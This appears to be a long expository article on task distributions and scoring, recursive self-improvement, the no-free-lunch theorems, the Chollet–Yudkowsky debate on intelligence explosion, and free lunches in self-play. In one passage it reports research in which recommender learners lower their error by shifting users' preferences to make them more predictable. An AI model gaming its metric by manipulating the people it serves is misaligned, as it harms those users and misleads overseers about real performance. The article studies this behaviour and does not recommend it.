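# Fixed task distributions and learners that generate their own curricula and goals

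## Learners, task distributions and what counts as a score

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a machine helps make itself, or its successor, more capable, so that each gain may make the next one easier. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics have replied that such improvement has a ceiling. Several of their arguments share the premise that the problems the machine faces, and the weight of each, are fixed before it starts to learn. The best known are the no-free-lunch theorems, by which all methods of search or learning perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

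Much of current machine learning does not use a fixed task distribution, because the problems change as the learner changes. Some programs learn board games by playing copies of themselves. Others build mazes to suit a learner's present skill, and language models write exercises and then train on them. Whether this matters to a ceiling on the learner's score depends on which problems we mean, those it practises on or those used to judge it. The two are easy to confuse, so we use notation to distinguish them.

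### A score is an average over tasks

A learner, A, is any system whose behaviour changes with experience. A task, t, is a problem together with a rule for scoring attempts at it, and s(A, t) is the score between 0 and 1 that the learner can expect on that task. A task distribution, μ (the Greek letter mu), is a set of tasks with a weight for each, where the weights sum to 1. The learner's overall score is then

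J(A, μ) = Σ μ(t) · s(A, t),

the sum running over all tasks in the set. In words: pick a task at random according to the weights, let the learner attempt it, and J is the score to expect. J depends on two things, the learner and the distribution, and it can rise through a change in either.

Two published measures of machine intelligence are weighted sums of performance across tasks. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) uses a finite list of tasks, gives each a weight of zero or more, and scores performance on each from 0 for failure to 1 for success. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance over every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments get more weight, with an environment weighted 2^(−K) if the shortest program that generates it is K bits long.

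Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because, as their *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many environments of unbounded complexity. They nonetheless held that their measure depends on no subjective criteria. That seems too strong, since somebody still has to choose μ, even when it covers every environment. The length of a program depends on the reference computer that runs it, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of that computer "highly nontrivial". The same paper defines a family of measures, one for every assignment of non-negative weights to environments, and treats Legg and Hutter's as the prototype.

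### Gain and redefinition

Suppose a learner attempts three types of task, A, B and C. (The A in J(A, μ) still stands for the learner.) It succeeds on type A nine times in ten, on type B half the time and on type C one time in ten. Under equal weights, it scores (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.50. Changing the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 raises the score to 0.72 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.78 without changing the learner. This is redefinition, because the increase comes entirely from the change in μ.

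Suppose instead that the learner makes up type C tasks, practises them, and reaches success rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Under the original equal weights it scores 0.63. This is gain, because the learner's success rates changed while μ stayed the same. The table also includes a learner that forgot some of type A while practising type C.

| Learner | Type A | Type B | Type C | J, equal weights | J, weights 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
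|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| After practice | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| After practice, with forgetting | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Comparisons that change both the learner and the task weights are hard to interpret. The unpractised learner scores 0.50 under equal weights and the practised learner scores 0.82 under the skewed weights, but the difference of 0.32 cannot be divided uniquely between practice and the change in weights. Practice accounts for 0.13 of it if one changes the learner first, but only 0.04 if one changes the weights first.

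The forgetful learner raises a different difficulty. Its score rose under equal weights, from 0.50 to 0.57, but fell under the skewed ones, from 0.78 to 0.66, and both results are correct. Judges can all agree that the learner has not got worse, whatever weights they prefer, only when no success rate falls and at least one rises. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) makes the same point about general-purpose software, where an improvement in one area may come with a decline in another, making it hard to claim that the new version is better.

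The same thing happens in real comparisons. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) takes three categories of image task (natural, specialised and structured images), draws every possible set of weights as a point in a triangle, and shades each point by the model that wins there. A model called Rotation wins when structured images have a large weight, but other models can win under other weights. Weights can also be implicit. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) observes that when all benchmarks count equally, listing one twice gives its measurements extra weight. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), leaving out a single benchmark reversed the order of two models, Terra and Luna, on measures of positive impact.

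A larger example is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average over a set of evaluations, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it scored 61 on the index, according to figures that the software developer Simon Willison quoted. That was the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On version 4.2 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on September 4, Astra scored 4 points higher than Sol. On version 4.3, a few days later, Astra scored 53 to Sol's 47 and tied with Fable.

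Part of the movement comes from one test, GDPval-AA v2, which covers economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations and uses the Elo rating scale, as chess does. In Artificial Analysis's component scores, Astra is ahead of Sol on most evaluations but about 45 points behind on this one. The test made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, released in June 2026, and 10% in version 4.3. It was no longer in the index by version 5.0.1, and Artificial Analysis now reports a later edition of it separately.

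Besides reweighting the index, the company replaced tests, repaired its grading and re-anchored a rating scale. One reason was that every strong model scored near the top of GPQA Diamond, a science test, so it could no longer register further gains. Another was that private test sets are harder for developers to game. Redefining an index can therefore be legitimate, but the 61 and the 53 are scores on different distributions, so the fall between them does not show that Astra declined. Whether Astra improved on Sol also depends on the version of the index. Astra did not outscore Sol on the version used at launch, but it led by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 on version 4.3.

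### Practising on one distribution, facing another

The index is an evaluation distribution, which consists of the tasks used to judge a learner and their weights. The training distribution consists of the tasks on which the learner practises. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) writes the training distribution as p_k, where k counts the rounds of training, because the mix can differ from one round to the next. A designer who samples practice levels from a fixed generator keeps p_k constant, while an adaptive curriculum changes p_k in response to what happens during training. The evaluation distribution can stay fixed in both cases.

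Curricula often create a gap between the two distributions deliberately, but the gap can do harm. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) imagined a self-driving car in a place where roads are seldom icy. A curriculum that seeks out difficult conditions will show the car ice again and again, so the car may come to treat ice as common and drive too slowly in fair weather. They found that if the car's observations settle whether the road is icy, the extra ice in training does not change the best course of action, provided that training includes every condition that occurs in use. The harm arises when the observations leave the matter open, because the car must then rely on how frequent ice is, and the curriculum has distorted that frequency.

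*DRED* (2024) measured a loss of this sort in Miner, a video game with many levels. Agents trained on an adaptively chosen mix of levels did about as well on that mix as other agents did on a uniform one, so the loss did not show in their training scores. The adaptively trained agents scored lower when tested on a uniform mix of the same training levels, and adding more training levels did not raise their test scores.

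Distributions differ in who or what sets them. A designer sets the mix of levels that a fixed generator produces and the weights of the Intelligence Index, while the world determines how often roads freeze. An adaptive curriculum gives control of the training distribution to the learner, or to a teaching program that responds to the learner. A learner can also shift its own evaluation distribution without intending to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can raise its accuracy by making better predictions, or by changing who its users are or what they like until they are easier to predict. Better prediction counts as gain, but making users more predictable counts as redefinition because it changes the evaluation distribution, even if nobody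 edits a table of weights.

Krueger and colleagues built a very small version of the problem. A learner has to predict two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step, which reduces later error. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this effect. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best. With this loop, learners could exploit the effect at high rates, though the measure of error was unchanged. In a simulated recommender, the outer loop also produced earlier and larger drift in users' interests. The simulated users were built to drift, so the result shows what the outer loop adds but does not estimate how much real platforms change their users' interests.

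### Agent, system and observer

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) defines self-improvement with the evaluator outside the learning system. The system is closed, meaning that it receives no input from outside and gives no output as it runs. It contains an agent, the learner A, which has its own inputs and outputs and changes over time. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance and so holds the evaluation distribution μ. Because the system is closed, the observer's assessment cannot reach the agent, which has to learn from internal proxies such as a reward function or a critic. If performance keeps increasing, Schaul calls the system and the observer together an improvement process. The definition includes the observer because the same system may not be improving according to a different one.

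Schaul's example is a hypothetical theorem prover. The observer cares only whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The system contains a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a reward of 1 for each new proof of a statement in the collection. The agent may also formulate lemmas, store them and build on them, so its training distribution grows with its skill, while the evaluation distribution stays fixed on a single task. The observer's score goes from 0 to 1 only when the agent finds that proof, yet Schaul describes the agent as improving well before then because it can prove a growing share of the collection. Measuring that earlier improvement requires a second, more graded evaluation distribution, which somebody has to supply.

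With these parts in place the main terms can be stated:

- Self-modification is any change that an agent makes to itself, whether or not its score moves. Yampolskiy's example is a computer virus that rewrites its own code to avoid detection and becomes no more capable. Schaul uses the word both for change without feedback, which has no direction, and for agents that rewrite their own internals.
- Self-improvement requires two things: the agent's own outputs influence its later learning, and J(A, μ) rises under the observer's μ.
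- Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which the gains also change how later gains come about.

The last term has no settled definition. Schaul requires only that the agent's outputs return as its inputs in a compatible form, as when a language model reads text that it wrote. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term to AI that speeds up AI research in general, and uses "self" in a purely structural sense. Yampolskiy requires a system that "gets better at getting better". *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns that into a test of whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces its next improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly looks for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates.

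A language model that writes exercises and trains on them easily passes Schaul's test. It is a borderline case under the stricter test, because training changes the model that writes the next exercises but not the rule that scores answers and updates the model. Good's argument depends on the stricter sense, since an explosion requires each gain to help with the next. The word is best kept for that sense when used without a qualifier.

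In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement and no fixed external evaluator remains. Nearly all the papers they surveyed concern bounded self-refinement. Without a fixed evaluator, rising scores are weak evidence of improvement. If the success rates of the learner in the worked example fell to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 while the weights moved to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its recorded score would rise from 0.50 to 0.68.

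The effect of a learner changing its own tasks depends on whether the evaluation distribution changes too. If only the training distribution changes, a limit on J(A, μ) for a fixed μ may still hold. The new tasks may only help the learner reach that limit sooner, or they may lead to scores that it would never have reached on the old tasks. If the evaluation distribution also changes, the limit may no longer apply, simply because performance on the original μ is no longer measured. The limits in dispute include theorems about averages over all possible problems and conditions on what a closed system can learn, such as Schaul's requirements of informative and aligned feedback, broad coverage of experience and sufficient capacity. The methods that might avoid these limits are self-play, curricula that choose or build the next task, environments that evolve together with the learner, and language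 models that write their own training tasks.

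## The no-free-lunch theorems and the case against general self-improvement

The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner has the same score J(A, μ) when μ gives equal weight to every possible problem over a fixed set of inputs and outputs. Under that weighting, a machine cannot raise its score by rewriting itself. Some critics of the intelligence explosion conclude from this that no machine can become more capable in general. The theorems are correct, but they rest on assumptions that people rarely mention when citing them in this debate.

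### Search when every problem counts equally

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the theorem for search. A search problem is a function f that gives each point in a set X a value from a set Y. The searcher cannot see the function but can query it one point at a time, hoping to find a point with a good value. A search algorithm is any rule that takes the points queried so far, together with their values, and picks the next point. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, any number of queries m and any sequence of values y, the theorem states that

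Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all functions from X to Y, and P is the probability that the algorithm sees exactly the values y in its first m queries. Every sequence of values therefore turns up equally often whichever algorithm is searching, and any score computed from the sequence has the same average. The theorem needs four assumptions:

- X and Y are finite. Digital computers meet this condition automatically, since they store numbers in a fixed number of bits.
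- The algorithm never queries the same point twice, or else the count includes only distinct queries.
- Every function has the same weight. There are |Y|^|X| of them, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets.
- The score depends only on the values seen, so running time does not count.

The eight functions from {a, b, c} to {0, 1} are enough to show why the theorem holds. Three digits give each function's values at a, b and c, in that order, so 011 is 0 at a and 1 at b and c. The aim is to find a 1. Search P queries c, then b, then a. Search Q is adaptive. It queries a first, then b if the value at a was 0 or c if it was 1, and then the remaining point. The table lists the values in the order each search obtains them.

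| Function | Values seen by P | Values seen by Q |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 001 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 010 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 011 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 100 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 101 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 110 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 111 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Each column contains all eight possible sequences exactly once. Any other search that never repeats a query would produce the same eight in some order, because two different functions always give different sequences. The search makes the same queries on both functions until it reaches a point where they differ, and it must reach one because its three queries cover all three points. The eight functions therefore produce all eight sequences.

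In particular, any search finds a 1 within two queries in 3/4 of the functions. Four of the eight functions have a 1 at whichever point it tries first, and two of the other four have a 1 at whichever point it tries next, for a total of six. The value at one point carries no information about the value at another, so no search can do better by using what it has seen.

This count depends on the ban on repeated queries, because a search that queried c twice would find a 1 in only four of the eight functions. Many practical algorithms revisit points, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the equal-performance result fails for them. Wolpert and Macready left revisits out of the comparison because they considered them waste that an algorithm can avoid by storing the points it has already queried.

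Wolpert and Macready also considered problems that change during the search, where a transformation turns the current function into another one after each query. Averaged over all the ways the function can change, every algorithm again performs equally well from the second query on. For this result, they required that no transformation turn two different functions into the same one, because the changing functions could otherwise converge on a region that suits some algorithms better than others. Algorithms can also perform differently when the change follows one particular rule. For example, if the points lie in a row and all the values move one place along after each query, a search that moves along with them gets the same value every time, unlike other searches.

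### Prediction from examples

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, reached a similar result for supervised learning, in which a program sees some inputs with their correct outputs and has to predict the outputs for others. Only errors on inputs outside the training examples count, so memorising the examples does not reduce the measured error. Error is measured by zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Under these conditions, for any two learners, there are loosely speaking as many target functions on which the first has the lower expected error as on which the second does.

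The eight functions illustrate this too. Suppose a learner sees the values at a and b and has to predict the value at c. Whatever it sees, exactly two functions fit, one with a 0 at c and one with a 1, so any rule for guessing is right half the time when averaged over the eight functions.

Wolpert illustrates the theorem with cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods by holding back part of the data and picking the method that predicts that part best. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst. Under the theorem's assumptions the two do equally well, although no practitioner would use the second. The working-paper version, Wolpert (1995), notes that this symmetry depends on the measure of error. Under quadratic loss, which squares the distance between guess and truth, a learner that always answers 0.5 to a question whose answer is 0 or 1 has an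 error of 0.25, while one that answers either 0 or 1 has an average error of 0.5. The first learner does better by hedging, although it has no more information about the target than the second.

### Problems with structure

If we keep only the functions that never decrease from a to c, four remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. A search that starts at c finds a 1 on its first try in three of them, while a search that starts at a does so only on 111. On the four discarded functions (010, 100, 101 and 110), the success rates are reversed, with 1/4 for starting at c and 3/4 for starting at a. Both searches therefore average 1/2 over all eight functions, but the disadvantage of starting at c matters only to someone who has to solve problems from the discarded half.

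Wolpert and Macready describe an algorithm's performance as its alignment with the distribution of problems. With the functions listed from 000 to 111, the scores for one query at c are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and those for one query at a are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Under equal weights, the two queries have the same average score, since each list contains four 1s. Weights concentrated on the non-decreasing functions (000, 001, 011 and 111) favour the query at c, which scores 1 on three of them, while the query at a scores 1 on only one. On this view, decades of work on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities) produced algorithms aligned with the tours that researchers care about.

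In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley sharpened the no-free-lunch theorem. They showed that all searches without repeated queries perform equally over a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that relabelling the inputs of any function in the set always gives another function in the set. The set of non-decreasing functions is not closed, because swapping inputs a and c turns 001 into 100, which decreases. The set {001, 010, 100} is closed, and every such search needs two queries on average to find the 1.

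Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the general formula for that average: if n of the |X| points are good enough, any search needs (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) queries on average to find one. If only one of a million points is good enough, that is about 500,000 queries. On this average, every method performs the same as blind search, which is far worse than practical algorithms perform on practical problems.

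Closed sets are rare. In the example, a closed set that contains one function with a given number of 1s must contain all of them. The eight functions fall into four such groups, with no 1s, one, two or three. A non-empty closed set is any combination of these groups, which makes 15 out of 255 possible sets, or about 6%. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved the general count, which is 2^C − 1 for C groups. With eight inputs instead of three there are nine groups and hence 511 closed sets, out of roughly 10^77. (Their preprint puts the proportion for this case below 10^−170, but the formula gives about 4 × 10^−75.)

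We can conclude little about practice from this count alone, because it treats every set of problems as equally likely, and the problems people face are not drawn at random. Igel and Toussaint recognised this and added an argument about structure. Suppose that some points in X are neighbours and others are not, and that in every function in the set, the values of neighbours differ by less than the largest difference between two values of any single function in the set. Temperature on a map is like this, since places a kilometre apart never differ by as much as the poles and the equator. Relabelling the points of the function with the largest difference, so that its two extremes become neighbours, produces a function that breaks this rule. The new function lies outside the set, so the set is not closed. The theorem therefore does not apply to a set of problems with such a limit on how abruptly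 values may change.

Unequal weights do not always break the tie. Igel and Toussaint proved that it survives exactly when functions that contain the same values in a different order have the same weight. In the example, 000 could have a weight of 0.4, each function with one 1 a weight of 0.1, each function with two 1s a weight of 0.05, and 111 a weight of 0.15. Every first query would then find a 1 with probability 0.35. A weighting chosen at random meets Igel and Toussaint's condition with probability zero. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that, under mild technical conditions, the theorem holds in infinite spaces only when the problem is essentially discrete or the function is constant.

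Yet knowing that the algorithms do not tie is not enough to choose between them. Someone who knows only that the eight functions have unequal weights has no reason to start at c, since the weights might favour the functions that decrease. Wolpert and Macready argue that structure justifies the choice of an algorithm only if the designer knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert averages over all possible weightings instead of all functions and gets another no-free-lunch theorem. So even when the original theorem does not hold for a given world, there is still the question of how a learner comes to suit that world.

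### The argument against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, creator of the Keras deep-learning library, used the theorem in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quoted and answered the essay at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In the passages quoted there, Chollet takes the theorem to show that general intelligence does not exist, because no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. He argues that intelligence makes sense only relative to a particular problem, and that humans are specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses. Tuning an agent's brain alone therefore cannot keep making it more intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt cannot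 raise a factory's output indefinitely. Intelligence can grow, he concludes, only if mind, senses and environment evolve together.

His argument is therefore about a brain that improves while its problems stay the same. It does not rule out a learner whose environment changes with it, and adaptive curricula and self-written tasks are meant to provide such an environment. The essay also includes arguments from bottlenecks and the pace of science, which do not depend on the theorem.

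Yudkowsky answers with the problem of predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next flip a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. After four heads and no tails, it still gives tails a probability of 1/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about 2/3. A predictor that treats every sequence of flips as equally likely gives heads a probability of 1/2 even after a thousand heads in a row. No predictor can beat this one on average over all sequences, because a predictor's probabilities for the possible sequences must sum to 1, so raising some means lowering others.

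However, the gains and losses differ greatly in size. If 1,000 flips split evenly between heads and tails, Laplace's rule gives the sequence that occurred a probability about 25 times lower than the 50–50 predictor does. If all 1,000 flips are heads, it gives the sequence a probability of 1/1,001, about 10^298 times higher than the 50–50 predictor does. Laplace's rule therefore does slightly worse on the many sequences without a bias and far better on the few that have one. The theorem compares averages over all sequences, and these averages do not show how favorable that trade-off is where biased coins are common.

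In its reply, MIRI then ranks predictors by how many kinds of regularity they can learn. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 suits only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule adjusts to a coin with any fixed bias, but it misses patterns such as HTTHTT, which a human notices. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no computer can carry out, ranks highest. It gives more weight to sequences that shorter programs can generate, much as Legg and Hutter weighted environments in their measure of intelligence. Each higher-ranked predictor copes with a wider range of orderly worlds and does little worse than 50–50 in a disorderly one. Humans can work on the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for, because regularities observed on Earth still hold there.

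Yudkowsky accepts that human intelligence is relative to a class of problems, but he holds that the class is very broad. He and Chollet therefore disagree about how broad a class a single learner can master and how much experience it needs to handle a new problem. The theorem settles neither question. On the second, Yudkowsky himself argues that proving a learner needs some experience does not prove that it needs a great deal. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human Go players after three days of playing against itself. This shows that learning can be fast, but Go is a single game with fixed rules, so the example leaves open whether learning can be equally fast across a broad class of problems.

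### What the argument would need

In Wolpert and Macready's framework, an algorithm is any rule that uses past observations to choose the next query. A machine that rewrites its own search procedure during a search still follows such a rule, because the rewriting depends on past observations. Search Q, which changes its plan after the first value, is a small example. Self-modification therefore gives no advantage when performance is averaged uniformly over all problems. Neither does adding a generator of practice tasks, if the generator counts as part of the search method.

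The no-free-lunch theorems limit actual machines only if the world's problems are unstructured, in the sense that each problem has the same weight as any version of it with shuffled inputs, or if the observer judges the learner equally on every possible problem.

The world appears to have structure. For example, nearby places have similar temperatures, a pattern that shuffling the map would destroy. In an unstructured world, past observations could show how common good solutions are but not where to look for them, so people and animals, like machines, could do no better than blind search. If the no-free-lunch theorems ruled out machines much more capable than humans, they would also rule out humans more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky makes this comparison more than once against Chollet's case.

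No observer could judge a learner on every possible problem. Consider functions that give a 0 or a 1 for each string of 300 bits. A full table of one such function has 2^300 entries, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Short descriptions are so scarce that fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table. A uniform average over these functions is therefore almost entirely an average over random tables too large to write down. Tests such as the Intelligence Index instead use finite lists of tasks that people chose because they cared about them.

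Even an observer who weighs all functions equally might have reason to prefer one algorithm. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm may beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it narrowly on many, so that their averages are equal. They later proved that the theorem does not hold for some kinds of self-play.

### Simplicity and the choice of distribution

Another response is to choose better weights for the average. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), replaced the uniform average with one that favours simple targets, meaning those with short programs. Under this weighting, some methods do better on average than others, and cross-validation can beat its opposite. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity ...*, connected this to actual data. If a trained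 model can compress a dataset's labels, the compressed length sets an upper bound on their complexity. From such bounds they derived informative accuracy guarantees in more than one domain.

These replies do not refute the theorem, because they drop its uniform average. They still bear on Chollet's argument, since they suggest that a single preference for simplicity might work across many kinds of problem, without a separate specialist for each. Their measure of simplicity is a weakness, because no program can compute the length of the shortest program for every target, and the choice of reference computer, already a difficulty for Legg and Hutter's measure, can matter a great deal for small problems. The replies also rely on the empirical claim that the world favours simple targets, and the evidence for it is that simple hypotheses have worked well so far. Wolpert's average over all weightings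 also includes worlds that favour complexity, which mathematics alone cannot rule out.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) extends the dependence on weights to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It treats AGI as a property that an agent can have only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a scoring method and a resource budget. Its central proof considers an agent that does well on one task and badly on another. The agent can qualify as general if all the weight is on the first task but fails if all the weight is on the second, so the claim that a system "is AGI" has no definite meaning without a specified distribution.

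Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof shows less than that. Suppose that a general agent must succeed on at least 95% of tasks by weight. The proof moves weight onto a task that the agent fails, and it has to move more than 5% to guarantee that the agent drops below the threshold. An agent that succeeded on every task in the original distribution would still count as general after any smaller change. Only an agent already close to the threshold could lose its generality through a very small change.

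Another of Majumdar's theorems concerns the least favourable distribution, the one under which an agent scores lowest. With finitely many tasks, that score equals the agent's score on its worst single task, because a distribution can put all its weight on that task. Majumdar uses this to rule out any standard of generality that an agent must meet under every distribution. Even so, practice raised the worst success rate of the learner in the previous section from 0.1 to 0.4, and its score under the least favourable distribution rose with it. The learner improved on that measure without becoming general in any absolute sense. The fact that generality is relative to a distribution therefore does not set an upper limit on self-improvement, but anyone who claims improvement has to name the tasks.

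### The need for a fitting bias

The theorems still imply that every learner, whether or not it improves itself, needs an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some answers over others when the evidence allows either. That bias must fit the problems on which the observer judges the learner. Starting at c, for example, is a good bias for increasing functions but a bad one for decreasing functions.

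A learner can acquire much, but not all, of its bias from experience, as Laplace's rule does when it learns a coin's frequency of heads. A predictor that treats every sequence as equally likely never learns anything, because no observation changes its next prediction. Laplace's rule learns because it assumes from the start that the coin has some fixed frequency. If the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, that assumption is wrong, and the rule's prediction stays close to 1/2 even though the pattern is easy to spot.

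A machine that writes its own exercises can sharpen a useful bias if the exercises share the structure of the problems it will be evaluated on. If they reflect only what the machine already assumes, practice may entrench the assumption whether or not it is true. For example, a learner that assumed all functions were non-decreasing, and practised only on non-decreasing functions that it generated, would start at c and have a success rate of 3/4 in training. Its success rate on the other four functions would be 1/4, but nothing in its training would reveal the mistake.

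## Whether the no-free-lunch theorems hold for self-play

The no-free-lunch theorem for search assumes that a method's score depends only on the values it has seen. In self-play, a learner trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, but someone who wants a strong player will often judge it against opponents it has never met. Wolpert and Macready showed in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005) that, because of this difference, some methods of self-play do better than others even when every possible game has equal weight. They call this advantage a free lunch. In the later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert still listed co-evolution, in which a candidate's success depends on other candidates, among the fields with free lunches.

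### A champion and its worst opponent

In Wolpert and Macready's model, a player chooses a move x, an opponent chooses a reply r, and the player receives a payoff f(x, r). A move can be a complete strategy, such as their example of a checkers program that stays fixed throughout the game. During training, the designer controls both sides and can try any move with any reply. A method consists of a search rule, which uses the results so far to pick the next training game, and a champion rule, which picks one move when training ends.

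The champion then meets an opponent whom the designer does not control. Wolpert and Macready score it by the worst payoff that any reply could inflict,

g(x) = min f(x, r), taken over all replies r,

which we can call the move's guarantee. The guarantee may depend on replies that never came up in training. Two games can therefore produce the same training record but give the same champion different scores, which the 1997 theorem does not allow.

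Their smallest example has two moves, two replies to each, and payoffs of either 1/2 or 1. That makes four pairs of move and reply, and so 2⁴ = 16 possible games. A move guarantees 1 only if the payoff is 1 for both replies, which gives the following counts.

| Guarantee of move 1 | Guarantee of move 2 | Number of games |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

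Suppose the training games give a payoff of 1/2 for move 1 with reply 2, and a payoff of 1 for move 2 with reply 2. Four of the 16 games fit these results. Move 1 has a guarantee of 1/2 in all four. Move 2 has a guarantee of 1 in two of them and 1/2 in the other two, for an average of 3/4, so it is the better champion.

The advantage remains when we average over all 16 games and all possible training results. After one reply to each move, a champion rule that picks the move with the higher expected guarantee averages 11/16. A rule that picks the lower one averages 9/16, and a rule that ignores the results averages 10/16. To prove the general case, for any finite numbers of moves, replies and payoffs, Wolpert and Macready likewise keep the search rule fixed and compare the best use of the results with the worst.

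This proof shows that the tie fails, but it compares a sensible choice with a perverse one based on the same data. Ordinary search has a similar gap between a method that returns the best point it found and one that returns the worst. The 1997 theorem excludes such differences because it applies the same scoring function to the values that each method has seen.

Wolpert and Macready also describe some methods as superior on all problems, a stronger claim than being superior on average. In the 16 games, the better champion rule never does worse than the other if both break ties in the same way. This is no longer true if payoffs can be 0, 1/2 or 1. After seeing 1/2 for move 1 and 1 for move 2, the better rule picks move 2. But if the untried replies give 1 for move 1 and 0 for move 2, move 1 has the better guarantee.

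### Which training games to play

A more informative comparison varies the search rule but keeps the champion rule the same. Wolpert and Macready compared a depth search, which tries every reply to a single move, with a breadth search, which tries one reply to each of several moves. In both cases the champion is the move with the highest expected guarantee.

With two training games, the depth search learns the exact guarantee of move 1. It keeps move 1 if that guarantee is 1, which happens in a quarter of the games. Otherwise it picks move 2, which has an average guarantee of 5/8, so its overall average is 1/4 + (3/4 × 5/8) = 23/32. The breadth search averages 11/16, or 22/32.

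| Training games | Champion rule | Average guarantee over the 16 games |
|---|---|---|
| None | Either move | 20/32 |
| One reply to each move | Lower expected guarantee | 18/32 |
| One reply to each move | Higher expected guarantee | 22/32 |
| Both replies to move 1 | Higher expected guarantee | 23/32 |
| All four pairs | Higher guarantee | 23/32 |

The depth search does as well here as a player who knows the whole game. If move 1 guarantees only 1/2, move 2 cannot be worse, so more information would not improve the choice.

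The gap between depth and breadth is wider in larger games. Consider a game with l moves, l replies to each and l training games, where payoffs can take any value between 0 and 1. With no training, the expected guarantee is 1/(l + 1). As l grows, the depth search approaches about 1.37 times that figure (exactly 1 + 1/e). The advantage of the breadth search over no training disappears, because a single reply to a move is weak evidence about the worst of l replies. When l is 10, the formulas give average guarantees of 0.091 without training, 0.100 with breadth and 0.123 with depth.

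In Wolpert and Macready's simulations, the depth search did at least as well as the breadth search in about 62% to 74% of games, depending on the number of replies.

Depth helps because a single low payoff can rule out a move, although a high payoff cannot establish what the move guarantees. Once a search has established that one move guarantees 0.6, it can abandon any other move after one payoff below 0.6. A search that pairs moves and replies at random keeps testing moves that have already been ruled out. It may also miss the worst replies. In a game with ten moves and ten replies, it could try 90 of the 100 pairs without seeing the worst reply to any move.

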